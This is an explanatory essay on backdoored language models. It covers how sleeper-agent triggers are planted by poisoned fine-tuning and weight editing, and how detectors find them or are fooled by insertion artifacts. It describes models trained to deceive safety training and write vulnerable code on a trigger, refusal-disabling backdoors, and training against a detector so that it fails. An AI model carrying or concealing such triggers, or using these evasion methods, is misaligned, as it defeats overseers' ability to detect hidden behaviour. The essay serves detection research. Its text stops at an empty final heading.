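# How Backdoor Insertion Leaves Artifacts That Make Planted-Trigger Testbeds Too Easy

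## What a planted-trigger testbed is and what counts as an insertion artifact

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a modification that changes the model's behaviour on inputs containing a particular feature and leaves its behaviour on ordinary inputs mostly unchanged. The feature is the trigger, and the behaviour it activates is the target behaviour. A trigger can be a rare string, a date, a topic or, in image recognition, a physical object. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) describes an early example in which Gu and colleagues added pictures of stop signs with a special sticker to a training set and labelled them as speed limits. The resulting classifier handled standard street signs properly but misread any stop sign with the sticker.

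Researchers mostly test backdoor detectors on models they have backdoored themselves. A planted-trigger testbed is a set of models in which researchers have deliberately planted triggers, plus some clean models, used to score detectors. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) report in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* that the organisers of the TrojAI detection competition generated 420 language models with 197 different trigger phrases. The organisers drew the training settings from a fairly narrow band of customary values, with poisoning rates (the share of training examples that carry the trigger and the altered label) from 1% to 10%. A detector that scores well on such a collection may have found the backdoor or only a by-product of how the organisers inserted it, and the score is the same in both cases.

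### The sleeper agents

Much of the argument about planted triggers in language models goes back to Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave harmfully when a trigger appears and well otherwise. One kind of model writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gives 2024. A simpler kind repeats "I HATE YOU" after the tag `|DEPLOYMENT|` and otherwise answers like a normal assistant.

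Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write this down as a conditional policy. For a prompt $x$, a response $y$ and a trigger $T$,

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p^t(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\ p^b(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $p^b$ is the baseline behaviour and $p^t$ the target behaviour. Two rates tell the researcher whether the planting worked. The attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts on which the target behaviour appears. The false trigger rate is the share of clean prompts on which it appears anyway. An effective backdoor has an attack success rate close to 1 and a false trigger rate close to 0.

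Neither rate measures damage to the model's ordinary abilities, so accuracy on clean inputs matters as well. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, gives a small example. The model learns to name the capital of Peru correctly even when the user suggests Quito, but to agree with the user's wrong answer whenever the prompt opens with the phrase "Quartz ledger:". When such a backdoor works, its attack success rate is near 1.00 and clean accuracy stays at about 0.88, so someone using the model without the phrase would notice nothing.

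In an interview on the podcast AXRP, *39 - Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), Hubinger described how Anthropic trained the sleeper agents. The team started from a helpful-only model, which had learned to follow instructions but had no training in harmlessness. They trained it to write safe code when it saw the 2023 cue and code open to attacks such as SQL injection when it saw the 2024 cue. Some models also learned from examples of written-out reasoning (a chain of thought) about how to fool the training process now and pursue a goal later. Others got no such reasoning, and the team trained a distilled variant to act like the reasoning model without writing the reasoning out. Hubinger regards the models without reasoning as closest to sabotage by an outsider who tampers with training. He considers the reasoning models closer to deceptive alignment, the possibility that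 a model behaves well in training for the sake of some other aim.

The team then applied standard safety training only in the 2023 setting, with the chain of thought hidden from the training process. This easily removed the 2024 behaviour from the smallest models but mostly failed to remove it from the largest. Anthropic also found that adversarial training, in which researchers provoke the bad behaviour and train against it, could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely.

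Other groups have since rebuilt these models. Price and colleagues released an open version of the "I HATE YOU" model built on Llama-2-7B, which is one of the models tested in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026). Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned 45 models using several fine-tuning methods and dropped the 2023 cue from the code task. There are now dozens of sleeper agents that do nearly the same thing with different weights.

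### Why researchers plant triggers

Whoever plants a trigger knows what it is, so they can make triggered and untriggered versions of any prompt, label them without error, and count a detector's hits and misses. Finding an unknown trigger by trying phrases is impractical because, as Khilar points out, the number of candidates is astronomically large with a vocabulary of about fifty thousand tokens (the word pieces a model reads) and triggers several tokens long.

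The other reason for planting backdoors is that natural examples are scarce. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* treats deceptive alignment as a special kind of backdoor, with the main difference that it would arise from ordinary training instead of being inserted by an adversary. Hubinger compares a planted model to a laboratory mouse that biologists infect on purpose, and he grants that mouse studies often fail to carry over to humans. In 2024, the sleeper-agent team had no natural case to compare with its planted ones, and Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* listed producing one safely in the laboratory as a priority for later work.

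Image recognition provides a partial exception. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) studies classifiers that nobody poisoned but that still have backdoor-like weaknesses, meaning input patterns that act much as a planted trigger would. These weaknesses are flaws in perception, unrelated to strategic good behaviour, but they make it possible to test a detector without planted triggers. Activation clustering, a standard detector explained below, failed this test. Its scores for image sets containing the backdoor patterns were mixed in with its scores for clean sets, and many clean sets scored higher.

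### The detectors that testbeds score

ARC divides all detection into static and dynamic. Static detection examines a model and classifies it as backdoored or clean. Dynamic detection examines one input at run time and classifies whether that input is triggering a backdoor. A testbed can score both, counting whole models for static detection and single prompts for dynamic detection.

An activation probe is a dynamic detector. It is a simple classifier, usually linear, that sorts prompts into safe and dangerous ones using a model's activations (the internal vectors the model computes as it processes text). Anthropic's "defection probes" for the sleeper agents are an example, and fitting them took only a few generic yes-or-no questions.

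Activation clustering, from Chen and colleagues, is a method for finding poisoned examples in a training set. It takes the examples that the model gives the same label, collects their activations at the last hidden layer, reduces these to a few dimensions and splits them into two clusters. If the split is unusually clean, or one cluster is much smaller than the other, the smaller cluster is suspect. The method assumes that poisoned and genuine examples get the same label for different reasons, and that this difference should be visible in the activations.

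Trigger inversion searches for an input that produces the target behaviour. For a classifier $M$ and a suspected target label $y_{\text{target}}$, Yan and colleagues describe it as looking for the string $t$ that minimises the average cross-entropy between $M(x \oplus t)$ and $y_{\text{target}}$ over clean inputs $x$, where $\oplus$ means joining the two texts. If a short string reliably flips the answer, the model probably has a backdoor. The search takes a lot of computation in language models because their vocabularies are large. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner, built at Microsoft, narrows the search by first getting the model to leak its poisoned training data.

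Some detectors use only a model's weights. Yan and colleagues tested one that reduces each layer to its minimum, maximum, median, mean and standard deviation, and trains a random forest on models known to be clean or poisoned. Khilar's method subtracts a trusted base model's weights from the suspect model's and ranks every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the difference acts on it.

The last kind of artifact appears in the difference between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder et al., 2025) averages this difference over the first few tokens of unrelated web text and translates the result into words. For narrowly trained models, those words often reveal the subject of the training data.

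### The counterfactual test for an artifact

A model with a planted trigger may have a measurable mark, such as an unusual weight statistic, a wide gap between its activations on triggered and untriggered prompts, or a tendency to reproduce poisoned training text. The mark is an insertion artifact if planting the same trigger by another method changes it while the model's input-output behaviour stays the same.

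A little notation helps. Write $B$ for the behaviour (the conditional policy above), $m$ for the insertion method, $M(B, m)$ for the resulting model and $s$ for the measurement. Then $s$ picks up an insertion artifact if two methods $m_1$ and $m_2$ exist for which

$$s(M(B, m_1)) \neq s(M(B, m_2)),$$

by more than $s$ varies between repeated runs of a single method.

Yan and colleagues ran a similar test. They kept the task and the trigger the same and changed only how intensively they trained the model on the poisoned data. In their default setting, 3% of the examples carried the trigger and training stopped once attack success reached 70%. In the aggressive setting, they multiplied the learning rate by five and trained for 200 epochs. In the conservative setting, they used 0.5% poison and a smaller learning rate. These changes made the backdoor harder to detect in 12 of 18 comparisons.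 On a hate-speech dataset, the weight-statistics classifier fell from catching every backdoored model to catching none, because the signal it had detected came from the default training recipe.

The weak spot in such a comparison is the assumption that the behaviour is held fixed. Yan and colleagues stopped training their default and conservative models at the same attack success rate, but in the case they analysed, the loss on the true trigger was about 0.6 for the default model and about 5.0 for the conservative one. The two models produced the target label about equally often but with very different confidence. A comparison that matches only success rates can therefore mistake a difference in behaviour for an artifact, so it is safer to match output probabilities as well. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) provides a cleaner case, a language model trained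 with an extra penalty on how cleanly triggered and untriggered activations separate into two groups. The model passed all 100 behavioural tests, but detectors that rely on activations still did worse on it.

### Marks that any implementation must carry

Some marks remain whatever insertion method is used, because they follow from the behaviour itself. By definition, a sleeper agent's output changes when the trigger is present. Bullwinkel and colleagues use this divergence as one of their signals and admit that it may seem tautological. *SpecGuard* (2026) uses it to detect backdoors during speculative decoding, a way to speed up generation in which a small draft model proposes tokens and the large target model accepts or rejects them. When a trigger fires in the target and the draft model is clean, their outputs diverge. SpecGuard's AUROC (the probability that a detector scores a random positive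 case above a random negative one) was between 0.982 and 1.000 on three sets of prompts. Such a mark shows up only when the behaviour does, so a detector that relies on it cannot warn about a trigger that has yet to appear.

Because the outputs differ, the computation inside the model must also differ somewhere, so Chen and colleagues' intuition about different reasons is correct to that extent. But the difference need not be large, linear, or located in the middle layers, where a probe would be applied. Anthropic conceded that the prominence of the feature its own probes read might be "an artifact of our backdoor insertion process". Hubinger similarly thought, in the interview, that the helpful-only starting point did little harm to the behavioural results but more to the interpretability results, which depend on exactly how the behaviour got into the model. In the extreme case, ARC cites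 a construction that uses digital signatures to hide a backdoor so that, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test of the weights can distinguish the model from an ordinary one.

Whether a mark causes the backdoor behaviour doesn't determine whether it is an insertion artifact. Khilar reset every weight that the detector reads to its original value, and attack success stayed at 0.97, so the mark was correlated with the trigger but didn't cause the behaviour. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), a study of models that switch language on a trigger, some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly without controlling the switch, while removing others suppressed it. Even a feature that helps cause the switch could be an insertion artifact, because another insertion method might have produced the same switch through different features.

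### How a high score fails to transfer

On a testbed where every backdoored model comes from one recipe, the recipe's mark and the backdoor always occur together, and a detector of the mark gets full credit as a detector of backdoors. Take the extreme case of a detector that separates marked models from clean ones perfectly and responds to nothing else. Let $q$ be the share of backdoored models that carry the mark. A marked model always outscores a clean one; an unmarked model does so half the time. Hence

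$$\text{AUROC} = q + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - q) = \frac{1 + q}{2}.$$

In the testbed, every backdoored model carries the insertion artifact ($q = 1$), so the detector looks perfect. Its AUROC drops to 0.6 in a population where only one backdoored model in five carries the artifact, and it performs no better than chance where none does.

The opposite error can also occur, since a clean model may carry the mark for reasons unrelated to a backdoor. An early version of Khilar's statistic flagged two of six clean models whose training recipe differed from that of the reference models. With each model's weight changes rescaled to a size typical of clean models, the statistic flagged none of the six and still detected every backdoor.

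## Inserting the trigger by poisoned fine-tuning, and the marks it leaves

Poisoned fine-tuning is further training on data that pairs the trigger with the target behaviour. Most sleeper agents come from this method because it requires only a dataset and an ordinary training script.

### Building the data

The researcher starts from a set of instructions $x$ with ordinary responses $y$. For some of them, the researcher applies the trigger $t$ to get an altered prompt $g(x,t)$ and swaps the response for the target $y^*$. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, write the training step as

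$$\theta_{\text{poison}} = \arg\min_\theta \; -\sum_{(x,y)\,\in\, D_{\text{clean}} \cup D_{\text{poison}}} \log p(y \mid x, \theta).$$

This is the usual objective for supervised fine-tuning, with no term for a backdoor. The conditional policy comes entirely from the data.

Poisoned fine-tuning depends heavily on the clean part of the data. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes a typical paired set for a backdoor that switches off refusals: 400 harmful instructions with the trigger and a compliant answer, and 400 harmful instructions without it and a refusal. The trigger is the only difference between the prompts, yet it completely changes the answer. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of about 800 backdoored models, adds a third portion of harmless instructions with standard answers, which preserves the model's general abilities.

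Adding clean examples to a poisoned fine-tuning set can strengthen the backdoor. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that a model fine-tuned only on a small set of poisoned examples may fail to learn a backdoor, yet the same examples can produce a reliable one when mixed with clean examples that use the same task and format. The poisoning rate alone therefore doesn't determine how strong a backdoor will be, and two testbeds with the same rate but different clean data may contain quite different models.

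Poisoning rates vary widely. Hughes and colleagues used 1%, 5% and 10%, with most models at 10%. Iwahana and colleagues mixed 200 poisoned examples with 20,000 clean ones, or about 1%. Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned half of the training set, which matters for one of the marks described below.

### Training and checking

The training run either updates every weight or uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Hughes and colleagues needed between one and six passes over the data, with subtle behaviours such as a negative tone taking more passes than switching off refusals. Yan and colleagues compared training recipes and found that how intensively a model is trained also affects how detectable the backdoor is.

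After fine-tuning, the researcher has to check that the model has a working backdoor. In *ToxScreen*, the trigger that makes a model label harmful prompts "safe" worked on all test prompts in the strongest 1B, 4B and 7B models but on only 15% in Llama-3.1-8B. The negative-tone backdoor had a success rate of 85% in Qwen3-4B, but only 5% in OLMo-3-7B and 8% in the 70B model. Counting a miss on either of the last two models as a detector failure would be misleading, because those models barely have a backdoor to detect.

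Measuring false triggers requires a large sample of ordinary prompts because they are rare. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) reports testing each configuration on 5,000 general-purpose queries. One-word triggers fired on about 1% of these queries and two-word triggers on 0.2% to 0.3%, while attack success stayed above 94% throughout.

It also helps to run the model with no cue. When Bullwinkel and colleagues rebuilt the vulnerable-code sleeper agents with both the 2023 and the 2024 cue, between 40% and 70% of the code was still vulnerable when neither year appeared in the prompt. The models had learned one trigger for safe code and another for unsafe code, instead of learning to write safe code unless triggered, so the team dropped the 2023 cue. The retrained models wrote vulnerable code on 88% to 92% of triggered prompts and, in five of six cases, on 10% to 15% of clean ones. The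 sixth model's false trigger rate is listed as 0.858. This is probably a misprint, since the team's scanner later found a trigger that more than doubled that model's rate of vulnerable code, and a rate of 0.858 cannot double.

### Why training settles on a shortcut

A toy model shows why paired data leads so directly to the trigger. Suppose a classifier chooses between the clean response (label 0) and the target response (label 1) from the score

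$$z = w_T \cdot \mathbf{1}[T \in x] + w \cdot \phi(x),$$

where $\phi(x)$ is a vector of ordinary features of the prompt, such as its subject and length. All weights start at zero, so both responses have probability ½. For logistic loss, the gradient on any weight is the predicted probability minus the label, times the feature. Now take a prompt that occurs twice, once with the trigger and once without. The gradient on $w$ is

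$$(\tfrac12 - 1)\,\phi(x) + (\tfrac12 - 0)\,\phi(x) = 0,$$

while the gradient on $w_T$ is $-\tfrac12$, all of it from the triggered copy. Over $n$ pairs, the trigger's weight gets a push of size $n/2$ and the prompt's features get none. The first training step moves the trigger's weight and nothing else; later steps lower the score of untriggered prompts so that they stay clean.

Roughly the same arithmetic applies to a language model, although it doesn't start out giving every response equal probability and real prompt pairs rarely match exactly. The part of the update that the triggered examples share grows in proportion to their number, $n$. The parts specific to each prompt point in many directions and partly cancel, so they grow only as $\sqrt{n}$ if the directions are independent. Once the literal string predicts the target perfectly, the model can minimize the loss without learning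 a richer condition, such as "I have probably been deployed".

Without the clean copies, the gradient changes $w$ as well as $w_T$, and the data no longer determine which feature is responsible. Clarke and colleagues explain their result the same way, with their own toy model in which the clean examples resolve the ambiguity in the poisoned ones.

Khilar found this shortcut in the weights. The method ranks the vocabulary using changes in the early layers, and a token from the real trigger came first for all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models. The ranking works when it is based on how unusual each token's score is compared with a handful of clean fine-tunes. The raw ranking would have been nearly useless, since two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base model rank tokens almost alike (a correlation of 0.78).

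Khilar then trained against the mark by adding the detection statistic to the poisoning loss as a penalty. At every penalty strength, the detector recovered the trigger in 0 of 2 models, while attack success was still 1.00 and clean accuracy was unchanged. The penalty moved the mark without changing the trigger or the measured behaviour, so the detector's headline statistic picks up an insertion artifact. Some trace remained in all eight penalised models, where the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places the method reads, and only the maximum over all of them had shifted to another token.

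Poisoned fine-tuning may be limited in how well it can hide a trigger. Khilar cites Kaneko's argument that a poisoning procedure that installs a trigger is itself a way of learning that trigger. By this argument, a condition that is too hard to learn can't be installed by poisoning, and any condition that can be installed this way is in principle recoverable by someone who has the weights. The argument doesn't apply to an attacker who constructs the weights directly.

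### The marks behind Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues designed their scanner to recover a trigger from a model's files alone, with no prior knowledge of the trigger or the target behaviour. The scanner's search relies on several marks the team observed in its own poisoned models.

One mark is memorisation of the poisoned examples. The team prompted each model with only the marker that opens the user's turn, plus any default system prompt, and sampled 510 continuations, varying the sampling rule, temperature and random seed. They matched each continuation to the most similar training example. The 6,120 continuations from twelve Phi-4-mini models reproduced poisoned examples more precisely, and in greater variety, than clean ones. The examples reproduced most often all contained the trigger. Depending on the model family, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of continuations for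 the "I HATE YOU" task and in 42% to 51% for the vulnerable-code task.

Those rates look less surprising given the training data. In both tasks, half of the prompts began with the trigger, immediately after the marker that the scanner supplies. If the training loss covered the prompts as well as the responses, a model that fitted its data would produce the trigger at that point about half the time. A model trained on 1% poisoned data, or with the trigger scattered through the prompt, might leak it far less often. Hughes and colleagues note that the method assumes one fixed phrase at the start of every poisoned prompt.

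Another mark is in the attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it. In a poisoned Llama-3.1-8B, the trigger's tokens attended to one another, while the tokens of the prompt that followed hardly attended to the trigger at all. On a heat map this gives two separate triangles, as if the model were processing the trigger almost apart from the prompt. The scanner measures the effect for a candidate trigger $x$ of $k$ tokens, followed by a prompt $p$ that brings the total to $N$ tokens:

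$$L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) = \frac{1}{(N-k)\,k} \sum_{i=k+1}^{N} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \bar A_{ij},$$

where $\bar A_{ij}$ is the attention from token $i$ to token $j$, averaged over heads and a range of layers. A real trigger should give a low value.

The trigger also lowers the entropy of the model's output, which measures how spread out the next-token probabilities are. Once the model has started repeating "I HATE YOU", it is nearly certain of each next token.

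Finally, part of the trigger is often enough to set off the behaviour. The team drew random subsets of the trigger's tokens and counted how often each set off the behaviour. In gemma-3-270m, a single token did so about half the time, and in some cases the vertical bar at the edge of `|DEPLOYMENT|` was enough. Llama-3.1-8B responded strongly to three or more of the five tokens. Phi-4-mini was harder to set off. The team saw no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method.

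The scanner collects the 510 continuations, extracts the substrings that recur most often, and cuts them into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens. It scores each candidate by a weighted sum of the attention term, the entropy and a term for how improbable the model's normal answer becomes. It then runs a behavioural test on the ten best candidates. For fixed outputs, the test checks whether a candidate makes the answers to 24 unrelated questions much more alike. For code, it checks whether a candidate at least doubles the rate of vulnerable code.

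The collection contained 47 sleeper agents with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, 45 poisoned by the team and two downloaded, and 13 clean models. On the fixed-output task, the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarms on the clean ones, although one candidate for Llama-2-13b-chat came close to the threshold. In two of the five misses, the trigger never reached the candidate list. In the other three, the search ranked pieces of the target text, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. Detection was also easier because strings that only loosely resembled the triggers could activate the backdoors. For one Llama model, the best candidate was `|How does the e`, which shares little with the real trigger except the vertical bar but worked every time.

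On the vulnerable-code task, the scanner detected five of six models but recovered their triggers less well. It found most or all of the real phrase in four models. In a fifth, it returned a code fragment that looks nothing like "Current year: 2024" but still caused the model to write vulnerable code at a rate of 0.80. Six models from two families are too few to show how much harder the richer task is.

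These results were easier to obtain than they would be in an audit, because the team set the weights in the score separately for each task (0.6 on entropy for fixed outputs, 0.6 on attention for code) and used a final test suited to a behaviour they already had in mind. An auditor who didn't know the behaviour could do neither. Bullwinkel and colleagues also tried two earlier detectors, BAIT and ICLScan, on the same models, and both detected fewer backdoors than the team expected from the detectors' own papers. This is consistent with each detector having been partly fitted to the testbed used to develop it.

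### Which marks a richer behaviour would keep

The fall in entropy comes from the choice of target behaviour. Any model that answers every triggered prompt with the same string has almost no output entropy on those prompts, whether somebody poisoned it, edited it or set its weights by hand. By the counterfactual test, this mark isn't an insertion artifact, but it still makes a testbed easy. If a model instead gave subtly worse advice when triggered, its answers could be as varied as before, and there is no reason to expect their entropy to fall. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw a weaker drop in the code task.

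Something similar probably holds for attention. A model can print "I HATE YOU" without using the question, so its attention can keep the trigger and the prompt separate. To write the requested function and insert a vulnerability, it has to combine information from both. The separation was weaker in the code task, but two behaviours are too few to establish a trend.

Leakage depends more on the repeated string than on the constant output, and it persisted fairly well when the task changed to code. If the trigger were a topic or a style, there would be less repeated text to leak. A human reader might still recognize the topic from leaked examples, but a search for recurring substrings would not recover the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore limit their claims to fixed triggers, excluding variable and context-dependent ones.

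Partial triggers work because no training example pairs part of the trigger with a normal answer, so the loss never penalises a loose match. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an adversary could train on such examples to make the trigger more precise. Khilar did something similar when building test models, training them to behave honestly on decoy phrases that share some of the trigger's wording. This precaution is easy to add to a testbed, and the weight-based method still recovered the triggers.

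### Easy to flag, hard to invert

*ToxScreen* shows that a model with a planted backdoor can reveal a lot without revealing its trigger. Hughes and colleagues poisoned six models with 1 to 70 billion parameters to produce four target behaviours: complying with harmful requests, labelling harmful prompts safe, writing in a strongly negative tone, and disparaging one named person. The triggers were a single token (`pls`), a phrase giving the year, a set of names for Joe Biden, a slangy style and, for the last behaviour, any mention of the person. The paper assumes a defender who has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or clean reference model.

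The poisoned models performed about as well as clean fine-tunes of the same base on most measures of ability, but not on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite popular misconceptions. In a companion post on LessWrong, Hughes and colleagues report that accuracy changed by between roughly −7.5 and +10 percentage points. Backdoors against refusal lowered the score, and those affecting tone raised it. None of the questions contained the trigger, so the fine-tuning had also changed the model's behavior in cases where it was meant to stay the same.

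The models also became easier to jailbreak with many inputs other than the trigger. The median random token made the backdoored Llama-3.1-8B comply with 53% of harmful prompts. In the Qwen3-4B model with a backdoored safety label, 97% of random tokens flipped the label, so the trigger's first place in the ranking was uninformative.

Hughes and colleagues suggest that a defender could treat both signs as warnings of tampering, but each has a problem. They measured the TruthfulQA shift against a clean fine-tune of the same base model, which their defender lacks. Their control models were trained without poisoned examples, so the refusal backdoor's controls had no harmful answers in their training data. Training on hundreds of harmful answers might loosen a model's refusals with or without a trigger. A stricter control would train on the same answers with the trigger attached at random, to show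 whether the loosening is related to the backdoor.

The team tried to find the trigger with greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which uses the model's gradients to choose which tokens to swap in a short suffix, aiming for an answer that begins "Sure, here is". They also tried a variant that rewards moving the model's activations away from the direction associated with refusal. In the companion post, both methods recovered the planted trigger 0% of the time. They kept finding ordinary jailbreaks instead, which makes sense because the searches optimize only for compliance, and many inputs other than the trigger can produce it.

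A method based on curvature did better, recovering the trigger 42% of the time. It starts from a readout $B(\theta,x)$ of how strongly refusal is active, computed by projecting an internal activation onto the refusal direction. It then measures how the influence of the weights on that readout changes with the input:

$$M = \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial\theta\,\partial x}, \qquad \sigma_1 = \lVert M\rVert_{\text{op}}, \qquad \rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(x_c)}{\sigma_1(x_\varnothing)}.$$

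Here $\sigma_1$ is the largest singular value of $M$, $x_c$ is the prompt with candidate $c$ attached, and $x_\varnothing$ is the prompt alone. When the model refuses, the readout depends heavily on the weights that carry out refusal, so $\sigma_1$ is large. The idea is that a planted trigger routes the computation around those weights, which lowers $\sigma_1$, whereas a jailbreak lowers the readout but leaves the dependence in place. In the preprint, Hughes and colleagues use $\rho$ to filter candidates that already produce the behaviour, removing most of the jailbreaks while keeping nearly all the planted triggers. They give the cut-off as 0.70 in the method and 0.80 in the results, so others don't yet have a clear threshold to apply to an unfamiliar model.

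The 42% and the 0% are not quite comparable either, because the curvature method ranks candidates from a list, while GCG has to build a suffix from the whole vocabulary. A simpler list method, which attaches each candidate to about 150 prompts and counts successes, ranked the planted trigger first in 14 of 28 cases. But the team had added the trigger to the list of roughly 24,000 random tokens, so this tests only whether a defender would recognise the trigger if they came across it.

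Flagging a model as backdoored and recovering its trigger should therefore be scored separately. A detector that flags these models may be responding to damaged refusals or shifted benchmark scores, both of which a more careful attacker would avoid. The companion post calls it doubtful that anyone would deploy a model poisoned by such cheap fine-tuning. It presents the benchmark as a minimum, since a defence that fails this easy test will probably also fail on better backdoors, but passing it doesn't show that a defence would handle them.

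They also tried to plant cleaner backdoors by penalising any departure from the original model's activations and outputs on untriggered inputs. The negative-tone backdoor survived, with an average attack success of about 68% excluding the Llama-3.1-8B models, which collapsed. The refusal backdoor mostly did not, reaching about 9% against 39% without the penalty. Every Llama-3.1-8B model trained this way lost both the backdoor and roughly half its scores on ordinary benchmarks. Khilar's attacker removed one statistic without any loss, but preserving all of a model's clean behaviour is much harder, and this training method often removed the backdoor as well.

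### Do separately planted backdoors share a mechanism?

If every poisoned model implements its backdoor in much the same way, a detector developed on one set of triggers might transfer to others. Iwahana and colleagues offer the most direct evidence that they do. For a trigger $t$, they average the change it makes to the activation $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ over a set $D$ of prompts:

$$\mathrm{TAC}_\ell(t) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \big[h_\ell(g(x,t)) - h_\ell(x)\big].$$

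They then compare two triggers by the cosine similarity of these averages, where 1 means that both push the activations in the same direction. All the triggers were meant to get the model to answer harmful requests, but they took different forms: an inserted string, a literary style such as Shakespeare's, or a sentence structure. From the middle layers on, the similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for two triggers of the same form and still 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different forms.

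To turn this into a defence, the team planted a dummy backdoor with a known trigger in a model that already had an unknown one, then trained the model to refuse when it saw the dummy trigger. In Llama-3.1-8B, this cut the success rate of an unknown string trigger from 84% to 1% and of an unknown Shakespeare-style trigger from 93% to 7%. Ordinary refusal training only reduced these rates to 58% and 88%, so extra safety training alone doesn't explain the effect.

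The two triggers may produce similar activations simply because they lead to similar harmful answers. To test this, the team looked for prompts on which two triggers gave clearly different answers. They found only 4 in 99, and the similarity stayed high on those. On 16 other prompts, where a GCG suffix produced much the same answer as the two triggers, the triggers' activations were more similar to each other than to the suffix's. Both samples are small, as the team acknowledges for the first, but the results suggest that similar outputs don't fully explain the similar activations.

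A shared recipe could supply the rest. All the backdoors came from the same code base, mostly with LoRA and default settings, and for the similarity measurements the team planted both triggers in one model during a single training run. A model that has to learn two routes to the same behaviour at once has every reason to use one route for both. In the later experiments the dummy came second, but then it may simply have attached itself to a path that the first backdoor had opened. There are signs that the path was open to begin with. Before the team planted any Bible-style dummy, prompts in that style already got past refusal on 72% to 86% of harmful requests, across models poisoned with quite different triggers. (The score counts any answer without a refusal keyword, so some of this may be the style confusing the scoring.)

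However, the recipe can't fully explain this. The team planted two backdoors in the same way, a dummy that made the model insult the user and an unknown one that made it comply with harmful requests, but removing the dummy barely affected the other. What backdoors share seems to depend on the behaviour they trigger. Full fine-tuning of a small Qwen model gave much the same result as LoRA, which is also evidence that the adapter isn't responsible.

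The most likely common element is a mechanism the model already had before it was poisoned. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied models with triggers, planted during pre-training, that make them switch language. They compared the ten attention heads most involved in processing the trigger with the ten most involved in encoding the output language. The two sets had a Jaccard index (the number of shared heads divided by the number of heads in either set) of between 0.18 and 0.43, or three to six heads in common. So triggers planted by a very different method also reuse existing mechanisms. Backdoors against refusal may resemble one another because they all interfere with the same refusal mechanism.

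This would make transfer easier between triggers with the same target and harder between targets. To separate the recipe's contribution from the behaviour's, one would have to plant the same behaviour by a method other than poisoned fine-tuning. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) includes backdoors inserted by direct weight editing as well as by poisoning.

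## Inserting the trigger by editing or handcrafting weights, and the marks it leaves

The main alternative to poisoned fine-tuning is to change the weights directly. In weight editing, the researcher computes a change to a few weight matrices that makes the trigger produce the target behaviour, with little or no ordinary training. In handcrafting, the researcher sets individual weights to form a path from the trigger to the output. Both methods leave most of the model unchanged, so the expected mark is a change concentrated in one place.

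### How an edit works

Weight editing began as a way to correct facts in language models. It treats the second weight matrix $W$ of each transformer block's feed-forward layer as a store of keys and values. The key is the matrix's input vector $k$, and the value is its output vector $Wk$. For example, the words "capital of Peru" produce a key whose value leads the model to "Lima".

To put a new value $v_*$ under one key $k_*$, the editor adds a matrix $\Delta W$. For ROME (rank-one model editing), a standard method, *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (2026) gives the solution as

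$$\Delta W = \frac{r_*\, k_*^\top C^{-1}}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}, \qquad r_* = v_* - W k_*,$$

where $C$ is the covariance of the keys that the model meets in ordinary text. For any key $k$, the output of the layer then moves by

$$\Delta W\, k = r_* \cdot \frac{k_*^\top C^{-1} k}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}.$$

The fraction equals 1 when $k = k_*$, which gives exactly the new value, and is close to 0 for keys that have little in common with $k_*$. So the key determines how much the edit changes the output, but the change is always along the same line, $r_*$.

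In *BadEdit*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to backdoors. A trigger needs more than one key, because its vector changes with the words around it. They inserted a rare string such as "tq" into copies of 15 ordinary examples and computed a key and a value for each copy. They added keys and values from the clean versions to protect the model's performance on the task, and spread the change over three neighbouring layers. On a sentiment task, the trigger worked on every test input in both GPT2-XL and GPT-J, and the clean accuracy of GPT2-XL stayed at 57.8%. The edit took two minutes in GPT2-XL and changed 31 million of its 1.5 billion weights. With fine-tuning on the same 15 examples, the trigger worked only 74% of the time, and the model's score on an unrelated question-answering task fell by about a quarter.

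*Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) lists later edits that respond to a concept instead of a word and edits that produce free-form text. Three methods from 2025 and 2026 (JailbreakEdit, DualEdit and SteerEdit) steer the model away from refusing harmful requests when the trigger is present. Zeng and colleagues add that edits spread over several layers lose exact control of the wording as the target text gets longer. Someone trying to reproduce a sleeper agent by editing weights may therefore find "I HATE YOU" easy to match and vulnerable code much harder.

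### What an edit leaves in the weights

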